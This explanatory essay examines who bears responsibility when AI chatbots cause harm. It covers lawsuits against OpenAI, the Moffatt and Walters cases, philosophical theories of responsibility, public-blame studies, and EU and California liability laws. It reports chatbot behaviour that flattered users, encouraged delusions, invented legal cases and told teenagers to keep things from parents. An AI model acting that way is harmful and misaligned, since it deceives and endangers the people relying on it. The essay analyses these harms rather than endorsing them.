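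OpenAI's third argument is a misuse defence, which attributes the harm to forbidden or unforeseeable use of the product. The company pointed to its terms, which require parental permission for users under 18 and forbid bypassing its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to act.

A use can be forbidden and still foreseeable, since a company that writes a rule against it has evidently foreseen it. Breaking a rule helps to explain the harm only if following the rule would have changed what happened. Deliberately evading a safeguard might meet that condition, because the model might otherwise have refused, but lacking a parent's permission does not by itself change what the model writes. The dispute therefore depends on whether the harmful replies required unusual effort from the user or came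 from the product's ordinary behaviour. No court has yet answered that question, which depends on evidence.

OpenAI describes Adam as a user who had agreed to its rules and was repeatedly offered help. His family says he was a vulnerable teenager, the kind of user the company should have expected, and that he was responding to a product designed to keep him talking.

The lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT are still at an early stage. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 of them in early 2026, including the Raines' case and one brought by Allan Brooks. By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves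 leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers in August to lead the plaintiffs' side. The families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) was published.

### What eight states say OpenAI promised

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had filed a similar case in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages.

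The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds while those products were harming people. The harms they cite include dangerous medical advice and the encouragement of delusions. They also allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and that the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion are evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told the chatbot, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

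These suits concern a different false belief from the one in Moffatt's case. The states say that OpenAI misled people about the product before they had read any reply, so what the company told everyone matters more than how one user phrased a question. The user in these complaints is a consumer, or the parent of one, who has to rely on the company's description because outsiders cannot easily test it.

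The company's motive may be harder to prove than ChatGPT's behaviour. A model can become agreeable without anyone planning it, as apparently happened with the April 2025 update. To show that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win trust, the states would need evidence of what its staff knew and chose. How much they must prove depends on each state's consumer protection law.

OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve them. It said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. It also wants rules that apply to the whole industry.

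These figures describe typical use, while the complaints mostly concern unusual cases. If 99 teenagers used ChatGPT for 8 minutes a day and one used it for 10 hours, the average would be about 14 minutes. The figures are still useful evidence that most teenagers do not depend on ChatGPT. The states' claims remain allegations.

### What a disclaimer can and cannot do

OpenAI's warnings helped to defeat Walters's claim, although they were not addressed to him, because a disclaimer can change what a statement means to the person reading it. Cason treated the warnings as part of what Riehl knew, along with his earlier experience of invented answers, and not as a contract that Walters had signed. She also counted the warnings as evidence that OpenAI had taken care.

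A disclaimer is a weaker defense when readers don't know that AI models can make things up. The Munich judges did not accept that readers were protected from a definite accusation because people generally know that AI makes mistakes. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* calls the grounds of the Walters ruling narrow and lists harder cases, in which users do not know about hallucinations or a company ignores repeated complaints. A warning that any answer might be wrong is also a poor substitute for correcting an answer the company knows is wrong.

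Moffatt's case did not test a disclaimer, because Air Canada never produced its contract terms. But Rivers's reasoning suggests that a company cannot excuse a misleading answer simply by putting the correct one elsewhere. A notice beside the chatbot's reply, telling customers to confirm refunds with an employee, would have been a stronger defence, but it would also have made the chatbot less useful, because customers would have had to ask twice.

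Warnings may lose legal force as chatbots improve. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, points out that people who come to trust these systems will be more likely to read their answers as fact, despite any disclaimer. A company's advertising can have the same effect. If the states prove that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable, a court may have to decide whether a reasonable customer would have acted on that promise or on the warning below the text box.

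Courts should also be careful about assuming that a warned reader is sceptical. Cason did not have to guess what Riehl believed, because he testified about it. Other readers may be less sceptical than they seem, since the warnings Ibrahim and colleagues tested did not measurably reduce a chatbot's influence.

The most useful warning Riehl received was ChatGPT's first reply about the link, that it could not read the document. Later replies contradicted this warning while the general disclaimer stayed on the screen. If ChatGPT had given the same answer when he sent the link again, it would not have accused Walters.

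## Ways to divide responsibility and prevention

The courts in these cases mostly decided who should pay, which is a separate question from whether anyone deserves blame and who should prevent the next mistake. Blame usually depends on what a person knew and could control. A party that did nothing wrong can still have a duty to compensate, just as an insurer pays for a fire it did not start. A duty to prevent harm belongs to whoever can still change something, even if they had no part in the first mistake.

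These duties can fall on different parties. Air Canada had to compensate Jake Moffatt because the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, but that finding does not show that any particular employee deserves blame. If an outside company supplied the chatbot, its engineers may have been in the best position to prevent another wrong answer. Several well-known theories of responsibility conflict less than they seem to, because each is mainly about one of these duties.

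### Machines whose makers cannot predict them

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person knows how it works and controls what it does. But a learning system can change the rules it acts on, so its maker may be unable, even in principle, to predict its behaviour. Matthias thought society must either stop using such machines or face a responsibility gap, in which nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. Narwane and colleagues connect this gap to co-produced deception.

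Nobody at OpenAI wrote the invented case "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", and nobody there could have predicted that ChatGPT would produce that name for Steven Schwartz. But OpenAI could foresee that ChatGPT would invent something without predicting the name. Similarly, an owner who lets an aggressive dog loose in a park is to blame for doing so, even though they cannot say whom it will bite. Releasing an unpredictable system is also a choice, and people can judge it by what the developer knew about the general risk.

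This objection narrows the gap but doesn't close it. OpenAI's own rules discouraged sycophancy before the April 2025 update, so the company knew about that kind of failure. Three-week delusional spirals like Allan Brooks's may have been harder to foresee. But once users report one, the developer can no longer call the next one unforeseeable. The gap is therefore widest when a product is new, and developers narrow it by investigating complaints.

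### Many contributors inside one organisation

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson proposed judging each official by what that person contributed, knew and was free to do, rather than blaming whoever is in charge or the whole group.

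Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) and described three other obstacles to accountability. People accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. Air Canada came close to blaming the computer when it denied liability for what its chatbot had told Moffatt.

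The April update is a good test of Thompson's approach. Some people at OpenAI built the new reward signal, others ran the A/B test, some testers said the model felt slightly off, and somebody decided to release it anyway. On Thompson's view, the testers who spoke up deserve less blame than those who overruled them. Outsiders can't assign blame much more precisely than this, because OpenAI did not say in its published account who made each decision.

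Even with complete records, the method might identify nobody at fault. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, so the people who worked on them might all have acted reasonably. The failure lay partly in how the organisation combined the changes. Nissenbaum's proposals help because they keep accountability separate from compensation. One is strict liability for consumer software, under which the producer pays for harm caused by a defect even if nobody proves fault.

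### Blame that falls on the nearest person

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) applies this idea to people who absorb blame and so protect a technological system. Its cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, automation shaped what the operators could see and do, but public accounts focused on their mistakes.

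Air Canada tried to make its customer responsible for catching the error when it argued that Moffatt should have found the correct page. A misuse defence can do the same to a user even if the harm came from the product's ordinary behaviour. Klenk (2025) notes in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that chatbots invite people to treat them as collaborators whose judgement they can defer to. This makes the problem worse, because users may become less watchful when others are relying on them to catch mistakes.

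But the person nearest to a failure sometimes does have control over it. Schwartz or LoDuca could have looked up the invented cases before filing, so the signer's duty to check is fairer to a lawyer than a similar duty would be to an airline passenger. Elish's idea is a warning about misplaced blame, and applying it requires a separate measure of how much control a person had.

One way to judge a user's responsibility for an error could be to measure how often competent people in the same position catch it. Even the AI-trained doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial did worse when given wrong advice, which suggests that a hospital should not rely on its doctors to notice such errors. If most trained people would have missed an error, punishing the person on duty is unfair and will do little to prevent similar errors.

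Klenk also discusses an argument that people who write with an AI system's help are open to blame if the result is bad, but do not earn equal praise if it is good. This fits the lawyers' position well, since a judge will punish an invented citation, but few people would much admire a sound brief that a chatbot wrote. The imbalance gives users a reason to check the results, though it may seem harsh.

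### Responsibility for everyone who contributed

In *Faultless responsibility* (2016), Luciano Floridi addresses harms that result from many individually harmless actions. He proposes assigning full responsibility by default to every agent that causally contributed, whatever it intended, though the default can be overridden. Because everyone knows the rule in advance, each contributor has a reason to take care and to press the others to do the same. The purpose is to improve the whole network, which doesn't require finding a culprit first.

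Floridi's rule works quite well among companies. Suppose one company develops a model, a second puts it in a health app, and a third designs the app's interface. None of them can avoid responsibility by blaming the other two, so each has a reason to ask what the others have tested.

Floridi's rule works badly for the users whose thumbs-up ratings helped to train GPT-4o. By default, it would make a person who liked a friendly reply fully responsible, together with OpenAI, for the flattery that other people received. Floridi could exempt such users because they lacked knowledge and control, but ordinary blame depends on those conditions, and the rule was supposed to work without them.

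Sharing responsibility can also make people less careful. In Skitka and colleagues' experiment on automation bias, two people working together caught no more errors than one person alone. Narwane and colleagues call for models of "distributed responsibility" for AI-driven deception. Anyone designing such a model would need to specify what each contributor must do, or each may assume that another has done the checking.

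### The party who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should reduce the total cost of accidents and of preventing them, within the limits of justice. One way is to make the party who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, called the least-cost avoider, pay for it. That party will then take precautions whenever they cost less than the harm, and a court does not need to decide whether anyone behaved badly.

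Suppose 20,000 customers a year ask an airline's chatbot about refunds, and a wrong answer costs 50 of them $600 each, or $30,000 in all. If every customer spent five minutes checking the answer, and their time was worth $20 an hour, the checking would cost about $33,000, which is more than the loss. If the airline could correct the chatbot for $2,000, it would be the least-cost avoider. The tribunal in Moffatt's case also held the airline responsible, although it reasoned differently.

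When an AI model invents court cases, who should check them depends on what needs checking. One automatic check by the developer to confirm that the cases exist takes less work than having thousands of lawyers look up each name. But the lawyer making an argument can probably check most easily whether a real case supports it. The duty to prevent a false belief may therefore need to be divided even when the whole error appears in one sentence on one screen.

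A false belief may keep the person who holds it from taking the easiest precaution. Brooks seems to be the least-cost avoider because he could have closed ChatGPT, but he thought he had to warn the authorities about a danger to the internet, so he saw a downside to closing it. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff addressed this kind of problem by asking who is in the best position to compare the costs and act on the comparison. For delusional spirals, this is much more likely to be the developer, which can study many conversations without being caught up in any of them.

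A court comparing the costs of precautions may have to rely on the developer, which usually holds that information and has the most to gain from exaggerating the costs. The cheapest solution can also be unfair. If it were cheapest for everyone with a history of psychosis to avoid chatbots, a pure cost comparison would leave those people to bear the harm, and only Calabresi's requirement that the solution also be just would prevent this.

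Thompson's questions about knowledge and freedom are the best guide to who is to blame, while Calabresi's are better for deciding who should take precautions. For example, a company can have a duty to add a citation check even if it doesn't deserve blame for not having one last year.

### Whom the public blames

Judges and juries often rely on common sense about causes, so it matters how ordinary people divide responsibility. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies with nearly 700 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read a short story in which a person and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated each one's causal role and blame from 0 to 100, and how far each could have foreseen the result. The table shows average blame in the first three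 studies. One story appeared in two of them, and its figures come from the second study, which was larger.

| What happened in the story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person asks the AI to make money, and it chooses to hack accounts | 50 | 74 |
| The person tells the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The AI chooses both the aim and the method | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells the person to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
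| The AI asks the person to make money, and the person chooses to hack accounts | 94 | 26 |

When only the person or only the AI chose the crime, participants put more blame on the one that chose it. When one ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, they blamed the person more in either role. They also distinguished blame from causal contribution. In the second story, they blamed the person far more, even though they thought the loss would have been about equally unlikely without the person (24 out of 100) and without the AI (22).

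In the fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the scenario, who had either skipped security tests or ignored a worrying result. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions. When the developer was mentioned, they rated the user as less of a cause, especially if the user had made an innocent request, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. This fits poorly with the idea that learning machines leave people with nobody to hold responsible.

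The fifth study described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. In the story with the innocent request, participants' blame of the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. The researchers recruited the compared groups separately, and the later participants were older on average, so the new description may not explain the whole drop. But if people blame a user less when they hear about more of the other contributors, a company has a reason to leave its own decisions out of its account of what happened.

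Somebody has to choose to hack a bank, whereas a false belief can form without anyone choosing it. The first story is the closest to Mara's, because the user asked for something harmless and the system went wrong. Opinions about chatbots are less settled than these averages suggest. In Shi and colleagues' interviews, the party people blamed most changed from one misleading reply to the next.

Critics often worry that human-like descriptions of AI shift responsibility from companies to machines. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 815 US adults. Most read one of two versions of a seven- or eight-page text about language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

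Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by responsibility in six short scenarios, before and after reading the texts. In one scenario, a restaurant's chatbot gave wrong information about allergies and a customer had a life-threatening reaction. When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of the wording on any of the three rankings. For the texts about language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on how participants ranked the developer or deployer, and was inconclusive for the user and the AI.

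To check that reading could change opinions, the researchers gave 97 participants articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but the evidence favoured no change in how they ranked users and developers. Views about responsibility may be stable, or a three-place ranking may be too coarse to show small shifts. The study is good evidence against a large immediate effect of wording, but it does not rule out a gradual one from years of reading about machines that "decide".

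### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union is about to apply a form of strict liability to software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the old law covers only products released before that day, so neither law would have covered products released on it. A correction in May 2026 changed the date. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their own laws into line.

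Older chatbots can come under the new rules later. The explanatory recitals in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the text prepared for adoption, treat a substantial update as a new product from the day the change is made. An update could qualify if it unexpectedly changed how a chatbot performs and made it more dangerous.

An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but need not prove that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider its presentation and design, so interface cues can count as evidence of a defect. They must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as mistakes caused by a lapse in concentration or the predictable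 behaviour of children.

Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person. A warning under the text box would therefore protect a developer less than OpenAI's warnings did in Walters, a defamation case. A misuse defence that relied only on the terms of use would also be weak if the company could have foreseen what the user did.

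The directive covers psychological harm, but only if it is medically recognised. According to the recitals, the damage must affect the person's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. A European user with an experience like Brooks's would need medical evidence, and in his case the clinicians disagreed. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt recover the price of his tickets.

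A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the harm. The recitals describe this fault as negligence and give the example of failing to install a safety update. A leading question would therefore not count against a user merely because it helped cause the false belief. If Mara had fallen ill in Europe after eating the rice, the developer could argue that she should have opened the link. It would be harder to argue that her question was negligent, since people ask chatbots about food because they do not know the answer.

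The directive treats other contributors differently. A third party's actions do not reduce what a liable company owes the victim. If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then try to recover part of it from the others. This addresses the problem of many hands by compensating the victim before the companies settle how to share the cost.

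The recitals also address Matthias's argument, at least on compensation. Under them, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The manufacturer is exempt if it proves that no available scientific knowledge could have revealed the defect while the product was under its control, although member states may limit this defence. A developer could hardly use this defence for sycophancy or invented facts, because researchers have documented both for years.

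### Whether a false answer counts as a defect

The rules are least certain about the information AI systems give users, which is the area that matters most for false beliefs. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but its recitals exclude information. This exclusion follows the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), which held that inaccurate and harmful advice about using a plant as a remedy did not make a printed Austrian newspaper a defective product.

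According to MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, AI companies might argue that a chatbot's answer is information, like the content in the newspaper case. The article points out that the newspaper case was much simpler, and that courts might instead treat a model as a service that a product needs in order to work, like the traffic data in a navigation system.

The most detailed answer so far is the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026). The institute, an independent body of legal experts, distinguishes information that a system only displays from information that it generates. It gives the hypothetical example of a social media post that recommends leaving a horseradish poultice on the skin for eight hours when the writer meant eight minutes. A platform that only displays the post should be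 treated like the newspaper, but if the platform's AI generates the faulty recipe, the company can be liable.

In a third version, most posts give the correct time, but the AI shows only the wrong one because its training favored long treatments. The institute thinks the company can be liable here too, because the system's selection caused the injury. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that harmed someone by showing them only evidence for their opinion might be defective even if every statement was true.

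These views are tentative, and the Court of Justice will make the final decision. The European Law Institute is confident that a defective companion chatbot would count as a product, but not every wrong answer would be a defect, because the public is entitled to expect reasonable safety rather than perfection. National courts will have to decide how many errors make a product defective.

Causation may be an even greater obstacle. Unlike a faulty brake, a chatbot's answer usually does harm only after someone decides to act on it. National law will determine whether that decision breaks the causal link between the answer and the harm. Under the directive, a court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut that presumption. The European Commission also proposed common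 rules of evidence for negligence claims but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Laws on oversight, persuasion and autonomy

The EU's AI Act aims mainly to prevent harm rather than compensate people afterwards. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, a tendency the article calls automation bias. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems with listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

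Article 14 would apply to few of the false beliefs described so far, because an ordinary chatbot conversation is not a high-risk use. For example, the Act lists as high-risk AI that helps judges research the law, but not a lawyer's own research tool. Awareness is also a modest goal, and providers would help the people overseeing a system more by testing whether those people catch its errors.

The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act could deal more directly with designs that exploit trust, because it is meant to cover dark patterns and addictive features. The European Commission consulted the public from July to October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so companies have no duties under it yet.

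California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators that know a user is a minor must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time for a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

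Another California law, Assembly Bill 316, took effect on the same day and applies to AI in general. It bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the argument that the tribunal thought Air Canada was making. It could also affect how jurors divide the blame, since participants given Carro and Lagnado's first story blamed the AI more than the user when the AI had chosen the method itself. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else, including the user, was at fault.
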